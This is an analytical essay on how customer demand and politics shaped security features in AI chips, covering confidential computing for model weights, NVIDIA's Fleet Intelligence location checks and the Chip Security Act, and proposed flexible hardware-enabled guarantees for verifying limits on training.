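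Two months later, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI publicly called for GPUs that could prove they were genuine, keep a model's weights encrypted until they were loaded, and have unique identities so that only authorised chips could decrypt the weights. It acknowledged that early versions were already reaching the market, and asked for investment to make them fast enough for large models. OpenAI may have asked NVIDIA privately before then, but its public call can't have caused either Hopper's protection or Blackwell's.

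NVIDIA needs a root of trust for its own purposes, but it has little use for hiding a customer's work from the cloud provider that hosts it. It probably would not have paid to develop that feature without expecting demand from customers as a whole. Some of that demand came indirectly from privacy law, since hospitals and banks have legal duties to protect personal data.

AI developers seem to have had more influence on recent products. Many of them rent "bare-metal" servers, which have no hypervisor and give the renter the whole machine. Lambda, a cloud company, says frontier teams want this for performance and security. NVIDIA had designed its protection around virtual machines, so it suited these customers poorly. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets leading AI developers run protected work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's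 *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) had added goals for platform and data-centre security, partly because the company was using bare-metal servers more.

Confidential Bare Metal is the best evidence that AI developers' needs shaped confidential computing in AI chips. No published contract makes a developer's order conditional on it, but NVIDIA had few reasons to build it other than to serve those customers.

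Developers have not always committed their own money and staff to what they request. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) urged hardware designers that had not yet added confidential computing to consider it. In February 2026, Anthropic's list of candidate security projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that by April it had chosen two other projects. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a supplier would notice that full adoption was still an idea to study and not the top priority.

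### Private data and valuable models

Some customers want to protect the data they send to a model, and others want to protect the model itself. The same chip can do both, but the two kinds of demand have different effects on safety.

Demand for data privacy is older and broader. SiliconANGLE's *Fortanix and Nvidia team up to enable confidential AI* (2025) describes a product for healthcare, finance and government customers that want to use AI on sensitive records. Large consumer companies also want to reassure their users. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta have protected services in production. Meta's service for WhatsApp uses GPUs in confidential mode.

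In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers built around Apple's own chips. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple promises to delete the data once the server has replied. Apple could do this because it controlled the phone, the server and the chip. The service shows how much a company will invest in data privacy when it expects privacy to sell more phones, but it doesn't show that Apple's demand influenced an outside supplier.

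Customers have other ways to keep their data private, which limits what they will pay for special hardware. Haslam (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that some big users now consider it vital to have disconnected servers and promises that no data will be retained. A bank that accepts such a promise may not pay extra for a chip that enforces it.

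Protecting models does more for safety than protecting customers' data, because it makes a dangerous model harder to steal. Data privacy could even work against safety if it prevented a developer from noticing that a customer was using its model to plan an attack. To avoid this, Anthropic has suggested that the protected part of the system run a request only if a program that checks for misuse has signed it.

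Until recently, developers could mostly protect their weights by keeping them on servers they controlled and letting customers use the model over the internet. Some customers now insist on running leading models on their own servers or in a cloud inside their own country. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that this puts pressure on developers, because a contract can't physically stop a customer from copying the weights. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, responded with a standard that keeps a model encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it has carried out this process on an H100.

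According to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026), Google already sells a preview service that lets customers run Gemini on Blackwell chips in their own facilities, with their prompts hidden from whoever operates the machines. NVIDIA says the same protection helps Google prevent unauthorised access to the model.

Customer demand for confidential computing gives developers a commercial reason to pay for model security. The theft of a model may never happen, and the loss it would cause is hard to estimate, but a protected chip lets a developer sell to a bank that would otherwise refuse its model. If such sales earned a developer $300 million a year, it could justify spending a good part of that on better protection.

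### The missing physical protection

Suppliers' guarantees still mostly don't cover physical attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them, and Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI developer's confidential product, lists deep physical access as a remaining risk.

This suggests that buyers have mainly paid for protection against a cloud's administrators, its software and its other customers, and have relied on guards and locked doors to prevent physical attacks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would depend on its cloud providers for physical security. That is reasonable when the provider is a large company with a reputation to lose, but much less reassuring when a customer has the developer's model on its own premises, or when a government inspector distrusts the owner of the building.

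Buyers' priorities are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's 2024 list included tamper-evident systems and remote switches that could wipe a data centre, so at least one buyer had asked for physical protection. Such protection is also much harder to build than an encrypted link. Demand could lead suppliers to add simpler defences, such as sealed server cases that detect opening, and Apple has fitted tamper switches to its own servers.

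### Bargaining power in 2026

Published estimates from 2025 and early 2026 of NVIDIA's share of AI chips range from about 60% to more than 80%. The lower figures include chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres. NVIDIA can still sell nearly everything it makes, so few buyers can threaten to leave over a missing security feature. The shortage varies by region, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* reports falling prices for rented GPUs in some.

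NVIDIA depends on large buyers too, since the biggest cloud companies provide more than half of its data-centre revenue. Google has designed a system that could connect up to 960,000 Rubin GPUs across several sites. An order near that size would give Google a chance to ask for changes, and it can move some of its work to TPUs if NVIDIA refuses. A developer renting a few thousand chips has neither that buying power nor its own chips to fall back on.

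Many smaller buyers also depend on NVIDIA for financing. In August 2026, NVIDIA and six financial partners announced plans for a $500 billion pool to help AI developers, cloud providers and other customers buy its chips on credit, according to Network World's *Nvidia*. Buyers who need NVIDIA's help to pay for an order have little leverage to add conditions to it.

Another of NVIDIA's financing schemes could encourage it to improve security. Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale* describes an arrangement in which NVIDIA supports a cloud provider's credit and receives a share of the provider's revenue from the chips. If customers paid that provider 5% more for protected chips, NVIDIA would get part of the increase directly. NVIDIA would then have a reason, which the makers of early TPMs mostly lacked, to make protection easy to use as well as to include it in the chip.

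### Custom chips

Large buyers can also get the security features they want by designing their own chips, but so far they have mostly talked about speed and cost. When Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, Google's cloud chief attributed the choice to price, performance and efficiency. Anthropic has also worked closely with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium and described that work mainly as a way to get more computing out of each chip.

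Using several kinds of chip makes it harder for a developer to secure its model. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model is only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that run it. If Anthropic protects Claude on NVIDIA's chips but not on another supplier's, a thief will target the unprotected ones. A developer that uses several suppliers therefore has good reason to ask all of them for the same protection.

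A customer can also work around its suppliers. Anthropic's 2025 design puts a small "loader" program in a protected virtual machine. The loader decrypts the model and passes it to whatever AI chip is available. The rest of the system can use the loader to run the model but can't read the weights. This makes Anthropic less dependent on chip designers, which reduces the pressure on them to build protection into their chips. The design is weaker than protection inside the chip, though, because Anthropic still has to trust the cloud's hypervisor.

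NVIDIA announced its protected GPU two years before Apple's Private Cloud Compute and three years before Google's Private AI Compute, so the threat of custom chips does not seem to have forced it to add confidential computing. Google even uses NVIDIA's chips to offer Gemini on customers' premises, perhaps because customers can buy servers with these chips from ordinary server makers.

OpenAI's new chip is the most direct test of what an AI developer asks for when it controls the design. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom in June. It said it had designed the chip from scratch to run language models, and described its speed, power use and cost at length without mentioning security. The chip may still have security features, since companies often keep such details private, especially for a chip they may not sell.

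An OpenAI job advertisement gives some evidence that security is part of the work. The *Hardware Platform Security Architect* would "Co-Architect Secure Silicon" with the company's chip designers and outside manufacturers, on a salary of up to $490,000, so OpenAI is evidently willing to pay for expertise in secure chips. Knowing whether Jalapeño can attest to its own software, or keep a model encrypted until it reaches the chip, would tell us much more about what this spending achieved.

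## Location checks on AI chips

Customers who pay for confidential computing mostly get the benefit themselves. A location check mostly benefits the US government, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether smugglers are taking them there from other countries. A cloud company already knows where its own chips are, so it has little reason to pay for a check. Yet NVIDIA built a tool that reports where chips are, and in November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use it.

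### How a delay limits the distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond that a message takes to reach it and return. Suppose a cloud company says a chip is in Singapore, and a trusted server there sends it a message. If the chip were in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, about 2,000 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least about 13 milliseconds. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, it would take at least about 25.

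| Reply arrives after | Farthest the chip could be | Could it be in Hainan? | Could it be in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Yes | Yes |

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. Signals travel through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy network equipment adds delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shanghai, or in Singapore on a congested network. If the chip needs 10 milliseconds to prepare its reply, the maximum distance calculated from the reply time grows by 1,500 kilometres.

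Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so achieving this accuracy requires a nearby server and a very predictable network. An accuracy of 20 miles is easily enough to tell Singapore from China, but not to reliably tell a data centre in Singapore from one just over the Malaysian border.

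Delay alone shows only that something nearby answered. A smuggler could send the chip to Shanghai and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply for it. The check therefore also needs attestation, so that only the right chip can produce the reply:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.

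The smuggler can't reuse an old reply, because the number is different each time. The computer in Singapore can't sign the number, so it would have to forward it to Shanghai and wait for the answer. The round trip through fibre takes at least 38 milliseconds. The scheme fails if somebody extracts the key from the chip, since the computer in Singapore could then sign the number itself. A state might be able to extract the key, but a smuggler without technical skills probably couldn't.

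Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. The US Commerce Department addressed this with a separate remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A data centre can also need a licence if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. To comply, a cloud company has to know who its customers are.

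### From the bill to the requirement

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification in advanced AI chips, according to Vietnam Star. The sponsors said the necessary technology already existed.

That July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August it published a statement opposing kill switches and backdoors, arguing that hackers would exploit them. But it distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

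This distinction meant that a product might satisfy both governments. In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. Tom's Hardware, which summarised the report, said NVIDIA had demonstrated the software only in private and had not formally confirmed it. That month NVIDIA announced an optional monitoring service, which it promoted as a way to keep chips running. The company repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

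The industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

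Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But his account fits with the private demonstration a year earlier. The two claims may also concern different things. It is fairly easy to estimate which country a cooperative customer's chips are in, while a check that withstands a determined smuggler might well have been untested.

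On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its monitoring service, by then called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company as saying the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export rules. NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover. It also hadn't disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

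Three days later, senators from both parties questioned Huang about the smuggling of NVIDIA's chips to China. Shortly before the hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of 4 December, it had not become law, and the negotiators had not released the final text.

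### What the bill would require

Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little in the negotiations, so the version a House committee passed in March 2026 is probably a good guide. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone had diverted the chip to a forbidden country, as far as practicable with techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect.

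The department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, a physical safeguard or regular inspections of the customer's site. It would not have to be new hardware. Measuring delays is one option. The final version should be similar, since Eastland describes it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

NVIDIA might therefore be able to comply by slightly improving Fleet Intelligence. Suppliers also have a reason to publicly understate what their chips can do, because the department could require only what was already feasible. This incentive makes Foster's account more important and gives some reason to discount the industry's warnings.

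Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could remove incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Frequent automatic location checks would make this harder, because a chip could not be moved elsewhere and still respond from its original location. But if a chip stopped responding, the operator could still claim that it had broken down.

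### What NVIDIA launched and what it collects

Press accounts disagree about when Fleet Intelligence became available. TechSpot described it in December 2025 as already rolled out, but NVIDIA said in its announcement that month that it was still developing the tool. NVIDIA was also inviting selected customers to try NVIDIA GPU Health, which is almost certainly the same tool under an earlier name, since the descriptions match so closely. The general release came in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates NVIDIA's technical announcement to 11 May. When NVIDIA says it introduced the tool in 2025, it must mean the December announcement and the early trials.

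NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the program on each server, called an agent, sends to the company:

- **Identity:** the serial number of each GPU, and identifiers for the server and its other parts
- **Network:** the server's public and private internet addresses
- **Configuration:** versions of the firmware, drivers and operating system
- **Activity:** power use, temperature, errors, and how busy the chip's circuits, memory and connections are

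The list includes no geographical coordinates and no measured delays. NVIDIA could time the connection at its own end, so the list is consistent with the Reuters report. A public internet address usually reveals the country too, but an operator can hide the country by routing traffic through another one. PC Guide reported that the delay method would be about as accurate as looking up the address.

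Customers can also supply the location themselves. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how they could sort their machines into "compute zones", such as data centres, states or countries. The release notes for *Fleet Intelligence* show that the agent later took over this sorting and that the service stores a "location" for each zone, but they don't explain where that location comes from. An auditor would trust a location based on timing and attestation much more than one the customer typed in.

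Fleet Intelligence includes attestation, but NVIDIA describes it as a daily check of the chip's firmware, not as part of a timed exchange. If the service checks the attestation's signature and the delay separately, a computer in Singapore could answer the timed messages while the chip attested from Shanghai. NVIDIA offers attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin chips. The agent can still report the serial number of a Hopper chip such as the H100, but the chip doesn't sign the report, so an operator who altered the software could fake the number.

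Reports also differ on who checks the locations. TechRadar wrote that NVIDIA would, while NVIDIA's announcement said customers would. Both have access to the data because it is stored on NVIDIA's servers, by default for 365 days. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA hasn't said whether it will share the data with the government outside audits.

### Operators' demand or political pressure

Fleet Intelligence could be a maintenance tool that happens to be useful for enforcing export rules. Its release notes mostly list features that only operators would care about, such as ways to mute alerts, filter errors by severity and trace failing memory. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) attributes the tool to growing demand from large cloud providers and businesses that want to get more work out of their chips, and notes that AMD and Intel are developing competing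 products. Operators also need some record of where their chips are, at least to send technicians to the right building.

NVIDIA also benefits. The service collects anonymous fault data from all its users, which the company plans to use to predict failures. NVIDIA could hardly get this data any other way, which may help explain why the service is free.

An operator doesn't need NVIDIA to estimate where its machines are, though. If Reuters was right about the use of delays, somebody wanted a location that didn't depend on the operator's word. NVIDIA later added inventory reports signed with its own certificate. These are also of little use to the operator, but they would help convince an auditor, or perhaps a bank that had accepted the chips as security for a loan.

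The best evidence of political pressure is that NVIDIA made the tool compulsory only abroad. American clouds have the same overheating chips as foreign ones, so a wish to improve maintenance for everyone would not explain the difference. Martin quotes the company's stated purpose as helping to "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". The announcement came the day before Huang was due to face Congress, and *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that it was a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

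Operators' needs and NVIDIA's own experience probably explain the monitoring, and politics probably explains the requirement. The reason for the delay measurement is less clear. Politics is the likelier cause, because Reuters reported the measurement seven months after lawmakers introduced the bill, but NVIDIA may have started work on it before then.

The commercial tool made it easier to satisfy Congress. By November 2026 NVIDIA already had a software agent that customers knew how to install, a service to receive the data and a way to sign reports. Without these, it would have had to announce a plan instead of a requirement. Customer demand can thus help get a safety feature built even if no customer wants that feature, because customers pay for most of the parts. In this case they paid indirectly, since they bought the chips and got the software free.

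### How much 100,000 chips is

NVIDIA said in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It hasn't published how many of its data-centre GPUs are in use in total, but other figures suggest that the tool covers a small share of them. For example, the tool covers fewer chips than the hundreds of thousands that NVIDIA runs in its own cloud service.

Sales give a rough upper limit on the share of chips the tool covers. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter. Even if it earned $100,000 per GPU, including the network equipment and other parts sold with it, it would have sold more than a million GPUs that quarter. The tool would then cover less than a tenth of those GPUs, and a much smaller share of all the chips in use.

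The chips covered so far also belong to owners who volunteered, and those are not the chips that inspectors worry about. Tom's Hardware made this criticism of the optional version and added that NVIDIA could not switch off a smuggled chip even if it found one. Requiring foreign neoclouds to use the checks should help, since they are the customers most likely to handle smuggled chips. But it will miss chips that a distributor diverts before any neocloud installs them.

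The tool is also unlikely to locate a stolen chip, because the new owner would leave the agent off. The old owner's dashboard would show that the machine had gone offline. An auditor could therefore use the tool to learn that 500 chips were offline, but would still need a site visit to find out whether they were in a repair shop or in China. NVIDIA says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

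### Whether tracking drives buyers to rivals

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, argues that the Chip Security Act and similar bills will lead foreign buyers to avoid American chips. The former congressman voted for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations. The column argues that the same thing is beginning in AI, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

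The satellite case is a reasonable warning about export licences, which can delay or prevent a sale. A buyer that only has to run a program on its servers has much less reason to switch suppliers. It also has fewer alternatives than satellite buyers did. The Act would apply to AMD's chips as well as NVIDIA's, so a buyer trying to avoid it would have to find a supplier outside American jurisdiction, most likely Huawei, and persuade it to export chips that Chinese customers also want.

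Huawei's growth in China is weak evidence about the effect of tracking, because the United States had restricted sales of the best American chips there for years, China's government encouraged companies to buy domestic ones, and no tracking law was in force. Companies there still wanted American chips. According to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though some may not have been delivered.

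China's objections seem to have influenced the product more than any threat from buyers elsewhere. When China's regulator summoned NVIDIA in July 2025, the company still hoped for large sales there, and a tracking circuit in every chip could have prevented them. Optional software with published source code, which could read a chip's data but not control the chip, was much easier to defend. By late 2026 NVIDIA had less to lose in China. It sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the October quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and was telling investors to expect nothing from the country.

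Buyers elsewhere have mixed views of tracking. The agent reveals how heavily an operator uses its chips, and a European or Malaysian cloud may not want an American company to hold that information when an American agency can audit it. Others, like the reseller with business in Malaysia, see tracking as a condition of getting chips at all. While chips are scarce, NVIDIA can replace a customer who refuses.

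NVIDIA's own requirement is more likely to lose it customers than the Act is, because the requirement doesn't bind competitors. A neocloud in Singapore that dislikes Fleet Intelligence could buy from AMD until the law covers both suppliers. Once NVIDIA has imposed the tool on its own customers, it therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a legal mandate. AMD's sales to neoclouds would also test the column's claim better than Huawei's sales do. If tracking puts buyers off, foreign neoclouds should start switching to AMD faster than American ones, which don't have to use the tool.

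## Hardware to verify how AI chips are used

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it is running an existing model for customers or training a new one. Companies or governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know which. They would also need to find out without seeing the models, which no developer wants to show its rivals.

The most ambitious proposal for verifying how AI chips are used is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a security system that engineers would add to AI chips. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the study. David Dalrymple, one of the study's four authors, came up with the original idea.

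### How the device would work

A flexHEG has two main parts, a small "guarantee processor" that watches the AI chip and an enclosure that protects them both from tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several ways to build it. The version they recommend for an outside research project would work roughly like this:

1. The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor sit inside a sealed enclosure.
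2. Data enters and leaves through a point that the guarantee processor can read, such as the network card.
3. The developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it, for example the multiplication of two tables of numbers.
4. The guarantee processor repeats a small random sample of these operations and checks that the results match.
5. It compares the record of the whole job with a rule, such as a limit on the amount of training.
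6. If the job meets the rule, it signs a certificate, which the developer can show to an inspector without revealing the model.

Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so it could repeat about 0.5% of the work. That is enough to catch a developer who lies often. If the processor picks its sample at random,

**chance of escaping detection = (1 − share of operations checked)^(number of false declarations)**

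A developer's chance of escaping detection is about 61% after 100 false declarations and less than 1% after 1,000. This assumes that the processor gets accurate readings of the chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings, because they pass through several other components before reaching the processor.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the developer promises. If the developer just has to prove what it did last month, inspectors only need to be able to tell whether somebody has opened the enclosure. If it promises never to exceed a limit, the device must also permanently disable the chip, for instance with a surge of voltage, when somebody breaks in. Otherwise the owner could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip without the limit.

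The device is "flexible" because its rules can change after the chip is installed. It would accept a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties, such as three out of five governments, had signed it. It could also stop the chip from working if the owner skipped updates for several months. These features are useful for a treaty but unattractive to an ordinary customer, who would be paying for a chip that other people could later restrict.

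### Counting a training run

Many proposed agreements would limit the amount of computation used to train a model, because it is a rough guide to the model's abilities. Counting the operations on one chip is fairly easy, but a large training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, to its own and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed, and update a count only when it receives a higher one. Chip A then records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. They estimate that this list would take up only about 30 megabytes even with a million contributors.

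A developer could still cheat by dividing one long training run into several short ones. It would save the partly trained model, bring it back as ordinary data and restart the count of operations. To prevent this, the device could require an auditor to inspect incoming data, or delay large amounts of unexplained data by a few months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27 and would wait a total of 27 months between them.

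### Cost and time

Petrie and Aarne estimate the work needed for a version that operators could add to existing chips:

| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing ones | 12–44 |
| Verified record of what the chips compute | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of basic rules | 4 |
| Automatic checks of more advanced rules | 10 or more |

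This adds up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of fitting the parts together. They estimate that an outside project would need a budget of $10–100 million and that the device could be in use within two to four years if it is easy to combine with existing hardware.

A version built into the chip would be more secure but would take longer to arrive. Changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and it might take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become useless for the most advanced work. If suppliers started at the end of 2026, chips with the built-in version would replace older chips for that work 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning to build so many data centres between 2025 and 2030.

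The designers don't estimate the price of a finished device, but they guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if a regulation required the device, and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a developer that spends $10 billion on chips, 1–2% is $100–200 million. One large developer could therefore pay for the whole design with a premium the designers consider minor, though the same money would also have to cover manufacturing.

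### Prototypes and who has paid for them

Existing prototypes cover only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use in detail. They also describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing software to keep a signed record of how a model was trained. The software relies on confidential computing features that processors already have. An auditor with the full logs could check them against the signatures, but the developer could still run another job without recording it.

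The known funding for flexHEGs comes mostly from governments and philanthropists. ARIA paid for the main studies. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for hardware to verify AI and planned to give out $2–10 million. It was also considering an initial grant of $2–10 million for a new organisation that would produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. Longview preferred designs that could run on existing chips. The chip location prototype it wanted to improve still depended on the server's ordinary processor working as intended.

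These are small sums for the chip industry. NVIDIA took in $10 million about every 11 minutes at its October 2026 rate. A supplier that expected a real market for verification could easily pay for the research itself.

Progress may have stalled because nobody will pay for the finished device. The recent history of confidential computing gives this explanation some support. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, but by 2026 NVIDIA was offering it for a rack of 72 GPUs. The encryption and attestation that customers wanted for themselves improved quickly, while the rule-checking processor remained a proposal.

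But the processor is also much harder to build. Petrie and Aarne say that automatic checks on a record of the chip's operations need significant research. On their schedule, even an easy project that began in April 2025 would finish in 2027 at the earliest, so it would not have produced a device by now.

The tamper-evident enclosure is a better test of demand because it needs no scientific advance. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt seals, locks and cameras for AI data centres within one to three years, and many data centres already have the cameras. A developer that wanted to prove its conduct could order sealed racks now and add the processor later. If developers don't order even the enclosure, a lack of demand is the more likely explanation, although a seal has limited value until somebody agrees to inspect it.

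### What developers have asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories warn that AI could soon speed up its own development, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

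The signatories ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. They name no hardware and don't ask their employers to buy any. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, which presumably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools. In the statements thezvi quotes, neither company promised money or an order. A supplier could infer from these statements that developers might welcome verification hardware, but not how many devices they would buy or at what price.

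In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises what he asked for:

- **AI companies** would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether a company was following its stated safety practices.
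- **Companies in democratic countries** would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- **Democratic governments** would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

People do the checking in the first step, and they could start as soon as a company let them in. Amodei also supported restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, but these limit who gets the chips and don't require the chips to report anything. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

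There is no public record of an AI developer issuing a purchase order, tender or procurement condition for workload verification hardware. Developers keep most of their contracts private, so such a request may exist. But a developer that wanted other companies to follow its example would have good reason to announce the request, and suppliers can't plan around demand they don't know about. Developers' more specific requests have mostly been for hardware to protect their own models.

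### Who would benefit

Nora Ammann and Dalrymple argue in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that commercial demand for verification already exists. For example, they say that developers want to make believable claims about their models without revealing how the models work, that data centres want to prove they haven't interfered with a customer's job, and that customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for.

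They compare AI to the used-car market, where good cars became easier to sell once odometers let sellers prove low mileage. Similarly, a developer that could prove its model was safe might win customers who would otherwise hesitate.

The comparison works best when the buyer cares about what is being proved. A hospital might pay more for proof that it is using the exact model its doctors tested, but it has much less reason to pay for proof that the developer's last training run stayed below an international limit.

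| What the developer could prove | Who gains most | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is getting the promised model | The customer | The customer |
| The data centre did not alter the job | The developer renting the chips | The developer |
| The model passed a safety test | Customers and the public | Cautious customers, or a developer that a regulator requires to prove it |
| No training run exceeded a limit | Rival developers, governments and the public | A developer or government bound by an agreement |

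The first two proofs are also the easiest to produce with existing attestation. So even if commercial demand exists, it might not lead to a flexHEG, because customers might be satisfied with a cheaper product.

Ammann and Dalrymple don't think demand will be enough. In the same essay, they argue that market participants are unlikely to develop the technology on their own, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and because markets often provide too little public safety. In economists' terms, they describe a need but very little effective demand.

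Even a device that customers paid for might not satisfy a foreign government. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect commercial designs to fall short because manufacturers prepare for weaker attackers and hurry to release new chips. Buyers also find it hard to judge a chip's security. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could produce a more trustworthy design, but Aarne and Petrie say such projects usually have limited resources and suggest that governments and philanthropists could easily provide more.

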